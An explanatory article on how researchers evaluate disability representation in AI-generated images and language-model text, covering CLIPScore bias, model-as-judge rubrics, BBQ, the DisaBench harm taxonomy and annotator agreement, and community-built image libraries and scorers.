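*TactileNet* (2025) describes a project that generates raised-line pictures for blind people to read by touch. The project relied mainly on expert reviewers because FID doesn't fully capture whether the lines are clear or the picture follows accessibility guidelines.

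### Two pictures of a disabled person

CLIPScore has a problem of circularity, because CLIP learned what "disabled" means from the same kind of captioned web pictures that taught image generators to draw wheelchairs. Take two accurate pictures for the prompt "photo of a disabled person". One shows an elderly man in a wheelchair, and the other shows a deaf woman with a hearing aid chopping vegetables. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without labels, but a simplified version with three invented ones shows how the score works:

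| | Person | Wheelchair | Hearing aid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Man in a wheelchair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Woman with a hearing aid | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The man's picture scores higher only because the prompt's embedding encodes a wheelchair that the user never mentioned. A generator that always drew the man would average 1.00, and one that alternated between the two people would average 0.82. A developer who trusted the score would choose the generator that draws only wheelchair users.

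Removing the stereotype from CLIP would not fully solve this problem. With any score given to individual pictures, a generator gets the highest average by repeating its best-scoring picture, so the average can't reward variety. Evaluators need to measure variety separately, across the whole set.

Massiceti and colleagues point out that developers have used CLIP to build both datasets and evaluation metrics. If CLIP helps select the training pictures and then scores the results, it can give a high score to a mistake that its own selection introduced.

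The high CLIPScores of INCLUDE-BENCH's wheelchair clusters fit this argument but don't prove it. The clusters came from different prompts, and a wheelchair is a reasonable match for "mobility impaired", so the comparison can't show whether the high scores reflect a stereotype in CLIP or pictures that fit their prompts.

#### A test with typical but wrong pictures

In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested whether automatic scores favour typical pictures over correct ones. One prompt was for an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks. For each prompt, they generated a correct picture of an unusual example, such as a penguin, and a picture with a wrong detail of a typical example, such as a robin. A score failed if it was at least as high for the wrong picture as for the correct one.

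CLIPScore failed on 72% of the pairs and PickScore on 70%. VQAScore and GPT-4o each failed on more than 45%, and GPT-5 on 24%. Human annotators preferred the correct picture every time.

Some of these failures may have little to do with typicality. A program that couldn't count bamboo stalks and had no bias toward penguins or robins would still fail half the time, so a failure rate of about 45% is weak evidence of bias. CLIPScore's 72% is harder to explain by chance. Ties also counted as failures. When GPT-5 failed on animals and objects, the average gap between its two scores was zero, so it had rated the pictures equally rather than scoring the wrong one higher.

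The results for people are more relevant to disability. These pairs varied religion, nationality and sexual orientation, along with traits such as wealth and intelligence. On average, VQAScore rated correct pictures higher for animals and objects, but for people it gave the stereotypical wrong pictures 0.70 and the correct ones 0.64. Roy and colleagues did not include disability, so higher scores for pictures with wheelchairs are still a prediction, though CLIPScore's record makes them likely.

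#### What an independent check would need

An independent check needs to establish who is disabled without using CLIP. Paired photographs, which could also test reward models, would work here. For example, a woman who uses a wheelchair for long distances and crutches at home could pose with each. She is disabled in both photographs, so both should match "a disabled person" about equally well.

CLIP might prefer one photograph for an unrelated reason, such as how much of the frame she fills. Scoring both against the plain prompt "a person" would help to remove that preference. If *s* is the CLIPScore, *W* the wheelchair photograph and *C* the one with crutches, the quantity of interest is

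$$D = \big[s(W, \text{disabled}) - s(C, \text{disabled})\big] - \big[s(W, \text{person}) - s(C, \text{person})\big]$$

A *D* reliably above zero across many people would show that CLIP associates the word "disabled" more with wheelchairs than with crutches. Similar pairs could test hearing aids, white canes and invisible disabilities.

Variety is easier to check independently. Lichtenberg and colleagues also calculated their Vendi scores with DINO, a model trained on pictures without captions, which therefore can't have learned which pictures usually accompany the word "disabled". But the scores don't show whether the pictures vary in the disabilities they show or only in shirts and hairstyles. People would still have to count the disabilities, or use a detector first tested on hearing aids and canes as well as wheelchairs.

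### A model as judge of canes and braille notetakers

A model that uses a rubric can separately check details that a single similarity score combines. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GPT-4o does this for two devices. A guide cane is a white cane that a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. A braille notetaker is an electronic device for writing and reading braille notes.

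The rubrics came from workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK. The one for guide canes required a straight stick about five feet long, with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and ruled out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. A picture passed only if it met every criterion. A researcher and GPT-4o each applied the rubrics to 50 pictures per device, made by five image generators:

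| | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 82% of the 50 notetaker pictures, but rejecting every picture would have produced 92% agreement. It passed about ten, and the detailed figures imply that fewer than three were among the four that the researcher accepted. Of the pictures GPT-4o approved, about three-quarters of the notetakers were wrong, compared with just under a quarter of the canes. A developer who used it to select training pictures of notetakers would collect mostly faulty ones.

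GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether braille cells were valid, which is worse than guessing. A braille cell is a small grid of raised dots, and it is unreadable if the dots are in the wrong places. The hardest criteria often concerned shape or arrangement, and participants considered many of them among the most important.

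Developers often have a language model write the rubric too. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one, its rubric required a braille notetaker to "include a display for visual feedback". Blind users can't read such a display, and it isn't characteristic of the device. A judge strictly following this rubric would fail a correct notetaker for having no screen and could pass something closer to a tablet. GPT-4o's rubrics for some of the Indian objects in the study, such as a white and gold sari from Kerala, were much closer to those from the workshops.

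The blind participants in the workshops wanted pictures of notetakers to show braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology. No model could learn this preference from photographs, because real notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one.

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and Johnson and colleagues did not try to optimise its instructions. A current model would probably do better, as GPT-5 did in Roy's test. A developer would still need to check the model on each device, because success with canes did not carry over to notetakers.

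#### Why these scores are hard to check

Researchers usually validate a score by collecting pictures that range from bad to good, having people rank them, and checking whether the score ranks them similarly. An earlier position paper by Johnson, Hamna and colleagues, *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities* (2025), argues from two community case studies that this method fails for things that rarely appear in training data.

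One obstacle is that the people ranking the pictures need to know the subject. A developer can hire thousands of strangers to judge pictures of dogs, but most of them would not notice that a braille cell was impossible. The other obstacle, which the paper calls "shades of bad", is that generators may not produce enough good pictures to rank. Only four of the 50 notetaker pictures were acceptable, so researchers can learn very little from them about whether a score identifies good pictures.

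Thieme's team described a generator that drew a braille display as a sheet of paper. Such a picture might well show dots, fingertips and a desk, which often appear in photographs captioned with the word "braille", so CLIPScore could plausibly rate it above a photograph of the real device. This is more likely because CLIP is poor at recognizing objects used only by blind people. If every generated picture in the test set had the same fault, people ranking the set would have no correct display for comparison, so their rankings would not expose the error.

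Real photographs can partly fill the gap. Johnson and colleagues used some in their rubric workshops because it was easier to find a photograph of a notetaker with a correct keyboard than to generate a picture of one. However, a score might then learn to tell photographs from generated pictures and only appear to recognise good notetakers.

### Multiple-choice tests of language models

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of grading prose. One of the best known, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), has nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. A question in its style might read: "A blind man and a sighted man applied for the job. Which of them was bad with computers?" The options are the blind man, the sighted man and an answer such as "can't be determined", which is correct because the text contains no evidence about either man's skills. Other versions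 add a sentence that gives the answer, to test whether the model still answers correctly when the facts contradict the stereotype.

For questions without enough evidence, BBQ calculates bias as

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

where *n* with the subscript "named" is the number of answers that pick one of the two people, and *n* with the subscript "stereotyped" is the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall bias. If a model correctly declines to choose 95 times out of 100 and picks the disabled person in the other five, it scores 0.05. That is close to zero even though every one of its mistakes followed the stereotype.

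Fewer than 3% of BBQ's questions concern disability, so a score pooled across all categories barely reflects how a model handles it. Even a perfect disability score shows only that the model doesn't jump to an unflattering conclusion when a question offers one. It could still write that a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment after making coffee, or recommend wheelchair ramps to someone who can't see. Most of the faults that disabled readers found in stories and posts were of this kind, and a model has no chance to commit them when answering BBQ's questions.

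### Whether language models can judge ableism

Studies seem to disagree about how well language models can identify ableism in longer texts. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* compared how models and disabled people scored the same comments. The models underrated the ableism in insults phrased as compliments, and some overrated it in a comment that objected to a slur. Smith and colleagues add that the study found the models' explanations cold and condescending, and different from disabled people's in moral framing and detail.

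Smith and colleagues' own results look much better for AI. They had GPT-4o mark the ableist phrases in its seven short stories about disabled characters, explain each problem and suggest a correction. They assembled a human version from annotations by disabled people. Just over 100 other disabled people, all with degrees and some training in diversity or disability issues, then reviewed both sets of annotations for a story about their own type of disability. The researchers told these reviewers that both sets came from AI.

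On average, participants agreed with each version 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and 32.7% had no preference. Participants found GPT-4o's version clearer and more consistent.

#### Different tasks

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that they tested different skills. The earlier one asked models how ableist a comment was, which requires them to recognise harmless comments as well as harmful ones. Smith and colleagues had already selected stories that contained ableism, so GPT-4o never had to decide whether a text was ableist. They told it to highlight "every single phrase or concept that is explicitly or subtly ableist".

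Participants also rated only the sentences that each version had flagged, so missing an ableist sentence didn't lower GPT-4o's agreement score. The 72.3% therefore measures how often people accepted its criticisms, but not how many ableist sentences it missed. The main fault in the earlier study, underrating disguised insults, would hardly have affected the result.

Agreeing with an explanation is also easier than reaching the same judgement independently. One autistic participant saw nothing ableist in the story at first but agreed with some of the points after reading the notes. The participant may have learned something from GPT-4o or may simply have been persuaded by it. Smith and colleagues' design can't show which happened, whereas in the earlier study disabled people gave their own scores.

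#### How the human version was made

Smith and colleagues made the human version by combining several people's annotations, including any phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. GPT-4o then drafted summaries of their explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited the drafts line by line to restore the original wording. Participants complained that the combined version was wordy and that its corrections didn't always match its explanations. Combining several people's answers could easily produce both faults, so the preference for GPT-4o doesn't show that it writes better annotations than one disabled editor would.

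GPT-4o also benefited from several attempts. When Smith and colleagues first gave it curated material on ableism, its annotations were often inconsistent and overly critical, so they tried other prompts and kept the approach that gave the most coherent results. The human annotators worked under tighter rules that required them to explain each problem in under 300 characters, in the objective tone of a spell checker and without personal anecdotes. These rules removed some of what lived experience could have added.

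The human version did better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, while GPT-4o did better at correcting them in six. These differences were small and not statistically significant overall, but they fit the idea that GPT-4o's advantage was in editing.

The studies' findings on tone are also closer than their main results suggest. Some of Smith and colleagues' participants found GPT-4o's feedback sterile or lacking in empathy, and described the human version as reflective and grounded in experience. One Deaf participant objected that GPT-4o had removed a mention of deafness, which weakened the portrayal of the character. A writing tool that did this routinely would replace ableist descriptions with ones that leave out disability.

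The results support using a language model to suggest edits that a writer can reject, but not to count instances of ableism in a text. A fairer test of counting would mix ableist stories with harmless ones and have disabled readers mark them before seeing any annotations. Researchers could then report how many problems the model missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Disabled readers often disagree about individual sentences, so researchers should judge the model's errors against the differences between readers rather than against a single answer key.

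## Evaluation led by disabled people

Comparing a model's judgments about ableism with those of disabled people assumes that disabled people set the right standard. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft defend this assumption in *DisaBench*, arguing that disabled people should help define harm and that people with relevant lived experience should judge it. Disabled people's judgments may deserve this role because they notice faults that others miss, or because the people affected may have a right to decide what counts as a fault.

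### Noticing more and having the right to decide

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* gives some evidence that disabled people notice more ableism than non-disabled people do. In the study, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated how ableist social media comments were, out of 10. The disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.15, and the non-disabled raters gave them 6.19. Their averages for harmless comments were almost identical (2.23 and 2.25), so the disabled raters weren't simply stricter about everything. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts that disabled people had called out. A non-disabled rater who disagreed with the call-out would therefore appear to have missed ableism.

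Factual mistakes are clearer evidence of what disabled evaluators know. One comment read, "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind." A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight, while Claude's explanation was only that the comment misunderstood disability. Such knowledge is specific, so a blind person may know nothing about dyslexia, and a sighted instructor who teaches people to use white canes may spot a badly drawn cane faster than someone who has just lost their sight.

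The right to decide how disabled people are depicted doesn't depend on expertise. Blind people in the UK asked for pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards. Real notetakers come with or without them, so this was a choice, and a cane instructor has no right to make it for them.

Whether disabled people should lead evaluation because they notice ableism or because they have a right to decide would matter if a model could notice ableism as well as they do. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, GPT-4's and Llama's average ableism ratings for the ableist comments did not differ significantly from disabled people's. The models still made errors that those averages don't show, and Llama also rated harmless comments as too ableist. If a later model matched a disabled panel on every comment, and noticing were all that mattered, a company could dismiss the panel and perhaps recall it occasionally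 to check the model. But the company would still have to ask disabled people if they have a right to decide, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't make an election unnecessary.

The five experts who labelled pictures for Xu and colleagues were researchers with long-standing ties to blind people and people with dwarfism. Advocacy organisations checked and refined the guidelines the experts applied, so the communities had some say over the rules but didn't judge individual pictures. Xu and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to change such guidelines later.

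### Prompts that disabled people write themselves

Researchers usually write the prompts for an audit, so disabled evaluators react to images they didn't request. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations...*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) instead asked 21 people with a wide range of disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs to write and edit their own prompts, on topics they chose and in the language they preferred. They designed the method to resemble everyday use.

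One result was a set of categories for the terms participants used. Researchers can miss these terms entirely when they write prompts. INCLUDE-BENCH, for example, tests seven words for disability, including "mute", but a person describing herself might instead name a diagnosis, a device or the help she needs.

Participants also identified harms in which disability intersected with race and class. INCLUDE-BENCH combines disability with age, race or gender, but it has no prompts designed to vary class. A woman who wants a picture of her own life may mention her illness, skin colour and rented flat in one sentence, and a generator that can depict each detail on its own may still fail to depict them together.

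Letting participants edit their prompts tests whether users can correct a bad picture, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Bennett and colleagues found that rewording prompts did little to improve the pictures. This matches Jess Smith's experience and undermines the common advice to write better prompts. Participants also described being harmed by pictures they had requested themselves. Someone rating a picture that a stranger requested can judge whether it is insulting, but hasn't described her own body and been shown the wrong one.

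When participants write their own prompts, one person may ask for a cane and another for an insulin pump, so researchers can't tell from the results which model is better or how often each fault occurs. They can recover some of that information by collecting prompts from disabled people and then running all of them on several models. Xu and colleagues did this with 400 community-written prompts for each of their two groups. This kept the participants' subjects and vocabulary but lost their editing and reactions.

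### How DisaBench defines harm

*DisaBench* tests text from language models. It began with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and with five one-hour online workshops for more than 100 disabled people. Participants came from several parts of the world and, between them, had all the major types of disability. Kim and colleagues based their list of harms on the failures that testers and participants found, instead of starting from an existing list.

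The team then grouped these failures into categories over five working sessions. Disabled contributors had in effect a veto, because the team dropped any category that the contributors did not recognise as meaningful, however easy it was to measure. Categories also had to be observable in model outputs, so the team would have dropped a harm that mattered to the contributors if nobody had managed to get a model to produce it.

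The result was twelve harms in five groups, with 175 prompts:

| Group | Harms, with number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm (10); lost social or economic opportunities (16); harm to identity, such as advice to hide a disability (23) |
| Representational harms | Dehumanisation (16); stereotyping and mocking (32); erasure (10); worse service or opportunities (12); pity and glorification (11) |
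| Behaviour reinforcement | Neurodiversity and learning (10); mental health (12) |
| Denial of human rights | One category (11) |
| Digital strain | One category (12) |

Digital strain and behaviour reinforcement are the most distinctive groups. A very long or badly organised answer can exhaust someone with dyslexia even if every sentence is true. Someone with agoraphobia who asks what could go wrong outdoors may get a thorough list that answers the question but reinforces the fear. Knowing that chatbots are unreliable doesn't protect either user, because the harm comes from reading the answer.

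The 175 prompts cover seven areas of life, including work, healthcare and voting. Of these, 81 are ordinary questions and 94 are designed to provoke prejudiced answers, for example by adopting an employer's viewpoint or treating a condition as exaggerated. Workshop participants suggested these tactics from their own experience with models.

### What the annotators found

Kim and colleagues ran the prompts on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 responses. Two of four annotators labelled each response harmful or safe without knowing which model it came from. When the two disagreed, a fifth person decided. The four annotators' lived experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision.

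| Model | Harmful, where both annotators agreed | Harmful, after the fifth person's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| All three | 17.5% | 23.6% |

These models are now well behind the best available, and the overall rate of harmful answers depends on the mix of prompts, more than half of which were provocative. The rate for ordinary questions, 13.9%, is more informative about everyday use, though the paper doesn't state whether it includes the disputed answers. Half of the relevant prompts about mental health led to answers that reinforced harmful behaviour, but there were at most 12 such prompts.

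The annotators also rated how severe each prompt was, and severity hardly predicted whether the answer would be harmful (a correlation of 0.11). Prompts rated 3.8 out of 5 led to harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with only 17% for those with the maximum rating. A likely explanation is that developers have trained models to handle blatant prejudice and given less attention to milder cases.

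Harm was more common in answers about vision (37.3%) than in those about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). The gap appeared in all three models and in nine of the ten categories that could be compared. But the prompts for the two groups were different, so the ones about vision may have been harder to answer well.

Two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector, caught 1% and 2% of the harmful responses, which would be about one and two of the 124 judged harmful after adjudication. This supports the claim that evaluation needs people, but it doesn't show that those people must be disabled. A non-disabled panel with the same instructions might have caught many of the same harms, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

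### What a kappa of 0.31 means

The annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses, or 27.2%. Raw agreement of 73% sounds respectable, but two people who both label most things "safe" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

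The published figures are enough for an approximate calculation. Both annotators chose "harmful" for about 67 responses and "safe" for about 315. If the disputed responses split evenly, each annotator labelled 26.4% of them harmful. Chance agreement is then 0.264² + 0.736², or about 0.611, and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.728 - 0.611}{1 - 0.611} \approx 0.30$$

Kim and colleagues report an average agreement among annotators of 0.31, ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. Some annotators therefore largely shared a standard, while others agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

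Kappa can also be low when raters rarely disagree, as it was for Mack and colleagues' label for healthcare and death stereotypes. If each of the two researchers applied that label to about 9% of the pictures, they would have agreed on 84% by chance, so even 90% agreement was only a small improvement on chance.

The same effect probably lowers the kappa for pity, which was the lowest in *DisaBench* at 0.09. Pity was not among the most disputed categories, which were denial of human rights and advice that harms identity, with a third of responses disputed in each. The pity category also had only 33 responses. If annotators agreed that 21 were safe and 2 harmful, and disagreed about 10, kappa would be 0.09. If they had agreed that two of those ten were harmful, it would be 0.34. This sample is too small to show that disabled people can't agree about pity.

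### Unreliable measurement or a contested concept

A low kappa across all 525 responses could mean that the measurement was unreliable because the instructions were vague or the annotators were tired, in which case better training would raise agreement. It could also mean that the annotators understood the task but disagreed about what is harmful, as informed people disagree about what is unfair.

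Kim and colleagues favour the second reading because the same instructions produced good agreement on physical harm and stereotyping, which suggests that the instructions weren't the problem. That argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any instructions, including ones that are vague about pity, would lead people to agree that a blind person shouldn't touch a hot pan.

The annotators' ratings of the prompts are better evidence, because each annotator tended to give the highest ratings to categories connected with their own disability, and tiredness wouldn't produce that pattern. They also ranked the categories in almost the same order, although their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how bad an answer has to be to count as harmful. For example, two people can agree that one answer is more pitying than another and still disagree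 about whether either is harmful.

Xu and colleagues' experts agreed far more often, with a kappa of 0.65 for pictures of blind people and 0.97 for pictures of people with dwarfism. Their guidelines listed specific faults, such as mechanical-looking eyes or a woman with dwarfism drawn with a beard. Precise rules help, but part of the difference comes from what was being judged, since it is easier to agree about a beard than about a tone of voice. The guidelines had also settled the arguable questions before anyone looked at a picture. High agreement therefore shows that the experts applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong.

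Having annotators label the same responses again a month later would help to separate the two readings. The measurement is unreliable if they often contradict their own earlier labels, and the concept is contested if they repeat those labels but still differ from one another. *DisaBench* reports no such test. Smith's study of short stories also found low agreement among readers who shared a type of disability with the character, so the disagreement in *DisaBench* isn't just a result of mixing disabilities.

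The disputes probably reflect both noise and real disagreement. Clearer instructions and more annotators could reduce the noise, but real disagreement is a reason to publish the spread of opinion, since averaging it would hide what the annotators think. In *DisaBench*, the harm rate would be about 13% if all the disputed responses were safe and 40% if all were harmful, a range that describes the panel's views better than the single figure of 23.6%.

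### Who settled the disputes

The fifth person, an adjudicator with expertise in red teaming but no lived experience of disability, labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe. Kim and colleagues report that this adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The 23.6% figure may therefore be too low.

The arrangement also conflicts with the right to decide, because a non-disabled person had the final say on the responses that disabled people had found hardest to agree on. The team could have replaced the single vote with a panel of disabled adjudicators, or given more weight to the annotator with the relevant disability. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators in future.

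All three authors were annotators, along with contributors from outside the team. They had helped design the categories and write the prompts, so they knew which harm each prompt was meant to provoke and may have been more likely to see it. Independent annotators would have been a better check on whether the categories make sense to other people.

The researchers work for Microsoft, which made Phi-4, the model with the lowest harm rate. They acknowledge that working for a company that builds AI could push them, consciously or not, to focus on harms the company finds easy to fix. Hiding the models' names from annotators was a sensible precaution against favouritism. The team plans to release the prompts and outputs, which would let others repeat the labelling. It plans to withhold the annotations to protect the annotators' privacy, so outsiders won't be able to examine who disagreed with whom.

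### Small panels and who speaks for whom

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that four annotators can't represent 1.3 billion disabled people. How much this matters depends on the panel's task. If one disabled person in ten would recognise a particular fault, a randomly chosen panel of four has a 66% chance of missing it, compared with 11% for a group of 21 and almost zero for a group of 100. Large workshops are therefore a good way to find kinds of harm, and a small panel can then label examples of them.

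These figures assume random selection, which none of these studies used. Kim and colleagues recruited their workshop participants through a disability employee network, which probably included few people who can't find work or whose disabilities keep them from working. Recruiting another hundred people from it would not correct this. The team also had no lived experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing, and relied on workshop participants and published research for those categories. People without that experience judged the responses about hearing, even though the project's premise is that such experience matters.

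People with the same disability also disagree with each other, and an organisation that speaks for blind people may not speak for a blind person who has never joined it. This is a serious objection to treating any panel's verdict as the community's. Developers have even less claim to represent disabled people, so these disagreements are a poor reason to leave the decision to them. Panels can limit the problem by publishing who took part and letting others challenge the rules.

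Language changes over time and varies between places, so any fixed set of rules has limited use. "Handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English, so Kim and colleagues argue that a version of *DisaBench* in another language needs new judgements from speakers of that language, not just a translation. The approach can also be used with other groups. Google Research's *Cynthia Bennett* page describes a list of language-model harms that researchers developed with trans and non-binary people through surveys and focus groups.

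### The burden of looking

Evaluators have to look at the harmful material they are trying to identify. Each *DisaBench* annotator read about 260 responses. About 60 of these were harmful by the final count, and many of those insulted or endangered people like the annotators. Johnson and Lewis (2026) cite research showing that representational harms take up users' time and mental effort as well as causing distress.

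Kim and colleagues limited sessions to 60–90 minutes and let annotators pass distressing categories to someone else. This can lose useful knowledge, since the person most upset by a category may also know the most about it. Xu and colleagues kept community members out of the labelling altogether, citing warnings that such work can damage people's mental health and exploit them.

Shielding disabled evaluators from insulting output can deny them a choice. A blind woman may prefer to read insulting answers herself rather than have a researcher decide which ones are insulting. It is better to tell evaluators what they will see, pay them properly and let them stop without losing the money. Evaluators can also suggest improvements as well as identify faults. Participants in Mack's focus groups, for example, suggested showing several varied pictures for one prompt.

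### Cost at scale

The size of INCLUDE-BENCH kept disabled people from annotating it. If two people each spent 15 seconds on each of its 119,680 pictures, the work would take about 1,000 hours in total. That is a lot of work for a university team, but a company that trains image generators could easily pay for it.

Nobody needs to look at every picture to estimate how often a fault occurs. The number of randomly chosen pictures required for a margin of error *m* is roughly

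$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a true rate of 24% to within three percentage points takes a sample of about 780 pictures, whether the full collection has ten thousand or ten million. Separate estimates for ten disabilities would need ten such samples. If a developer wants to check every picture before a user sees it, sampling doesn't help, and only software can do the checking.

Other difficulties are harder to reduce. Developers release new models every few months, and each may introduce faults that existing guidelines don't cover. Xu and colleagues stress that working with a community depends on trust, which takes sustained contact to build and can't be sped up by engineering. An interview study with 25 practitioners, also listed on Google Research's page, identified systemic obstacles to dealing with AI's effects on disabled users, so money alone may not be enough.

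A cheaper option is to let ordinary users report problems. Mack and colleagues describe several tools for this and cite a TikTok user who noticed that Midjourney kept drawing autistic people as white men. Reports from millions of users cover far more situations than any panel could. But they arrive only after someone has seen the picture or followed a model's advice, and a user who doesn't know the advice is dangerous has no reason to report it.

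## Image collections and automatic scorers built with communities

Disabled people can't look at every picture a generator makes, but software could apply their judgements if it learned them well enough. Researchers at Microsoft have tried this with three disability organisations. The organisations decided how they wanted others to see their members, and the researchers trained a small model to score new pictures by that standard.

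### Defining preferred representation before measuring it

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, from November 2026, defines preferred representation as the way a community wishes to appear in visual media. Following work in the social sciences, the paper separates defining a concept from measuring it. For example, a government that wants to count poor households must first decide what poverty is, then choose survey questions to measure it. If the count looks wrong, the problem may be the definition or the questions.

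The community defines good representation through a Community Library, a collection of about 400 real photographs with notes on why the community chose each one. A model called the Community Scorer measures representation by predicting how the community's representative would rate a generated picture from 1 to 5. Researchers can improve the scorer, but they have no special authority over the library. As Anja Thieme says in Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, "There isn't a ground truth for how people should be represented."

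A picture can be accurate and still not be what a community wants. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wants braille displays shown accurately, but a picture of a display alone on a table would not change the minds of the many Kenyans who think there is little point in educating blind children who may never find work. The organisation therefore also wants pictures to show blind students using the displays.

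### How three organisations chose their pictures

Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with the organisations, which they had chosen partly because of Microsoft's internal review of generated pictures. Each organisation received funding and had a project lead who spent three days a week on the work and consulted other members.

| Organisation | Size | People consulted | Missing from the consultation |
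|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa (Kenya) | Over 3,000 learners | 16 at a workshop, and more than 50 during later visits | Rural members and children, at the workshop |
| Short Stature Society of Kenya | Over 600 members | 57 | Elderly members |
| Little People of America | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, among others |

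The work had six steps:

1. The lead picked about ten photographs that represented the community well and explained each choice.
2. The lead arranged the main themes as an imaginary magazine, with a cover and about five feature pages.
3. Other members discussed the themes and suggested changes.
4. The lead collected photographs for the library. The suggested plan was five themes with four sub-themes each, and about 20 photographs per sub-theme.
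5. For each photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and marked up to five important people, animals or objects. GPT-4o drafted a prompt from the photograph and the explanation, and the lead corrected it.
6. The lead rated about 300 generated pictures.

The researchers started with photographs because colleagues who tried the exercise with words alone named values such as independence but couldn't say what these would look like in a picture.

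The organisations interpreted the same themes differently. All three included work, but Little People of America showed people doing everyday jobs, while the Short Stature Society emphasised leaders such as politicians, alongside bartenders and tea pickers. The Kenyan organisations prioritised education, and the American one prioritised family, friendship and celebration. The two organisations for people with dwarfism produced quite different definitions, which is a good reason not to build one library for everyone with the condition.

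An organisation's work can also affect which pictures it collects. The Kilimanjaro lead's job is testing assistive technology, and almost all of his education pictures showed people using it. He had good reasons, but a generator trained on these pictures might rarely show a blind student without a device.

### Disputes over what to show

The 16 people at the Kilimanjaro workshop lived in Nairobi and had formal jobs. Some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, although they accepted that leaving out rural members would ignore those members' wishes. The lead didn't want urban members to impose their view, so he proposed consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the tension persisted. A few weeks later, he visited rural areas and met many blind farmers. He had assumed blind people didn't farm, and he added farming to the library. The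 visits made it much harder to justify leaving farmers out, though the urban members could still have been right about how outsiders would see such pictures.

The American lead discussed a photograph related to "separation staring", in which average-height people gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI should instead imagine a future in which people with dwarfism are more integrated. She was open to this but said she would still feel "validated" if some pictures included the staring, because it is part of her community's history and present life. Including it in only some pictures would acknowledge a common experience without making every picture about strangers' reactions.

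She also had to represent about 400 types of dwarfism. A library of 400 photographs could show each type only once, with no room for people with the same type at different ages or in different jobs. Many types look similar, so one photograph can partly represent several, but she still had to weigh common body types against rare ones. At the end of the project, she wanted more pictures of the rarer types.

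Consent was a practical problem because one person can't easily agree on behalf of everyone in a group photograph. Kilimanjaro's members decided to exclude pictures that showed strangers and to ask permission from people they knew, such as relatives. The lead arranged to photograph children through schools, with their guardians' approval. The American lead avoided the need for guardians' approval by asking adults to donate their own childhood photographs. This solved the legal problem, though some clothes and equipment may look dated.

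### The unsafe stepping stool

The lead of the Short Stature Society rated one generated picture "bad", or 2 out of 5. It showed a student of short stature on a stepping stool in a classroom. She liked how it showed the blackboard, but thought the student looked like a child in uniform among average-height classmates. She also considered the stool dangerous, because the ones her community uses fold up and have a second step so that people don't easily fall.

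Software that checks pictures against their prompts would probably have accepted the stool, because the prompt asked for one. The lead noticed the problem because she knows how people use these stools. But her rating of 2 reflects both the stool and the childlike figure, and written comments were optional. A model trained only on the ratings has no information about which fault lowered the score. If childlike figures are more common than bad stools in the 300 pictures, the model may learn to give lower scores for the figures but not for the stools.

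A picture can also get a high overall rating despite a badly drawn device. The Kilimanjaro lead would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind student using a device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was imperfect. Under the rubrics from the British workshops, the same picture would have failed for a single wrong detail. Neither approach is mistaken, but a developer who needs accurate braille notetakers can't rely on a Community Scorer alone.

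### Training the scorers

For each community, the researchers took 100 prompts from the library and had Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo each make a picture for every prompt. They chose generators of varying quality so the scorer would receive both good and bad pictures.

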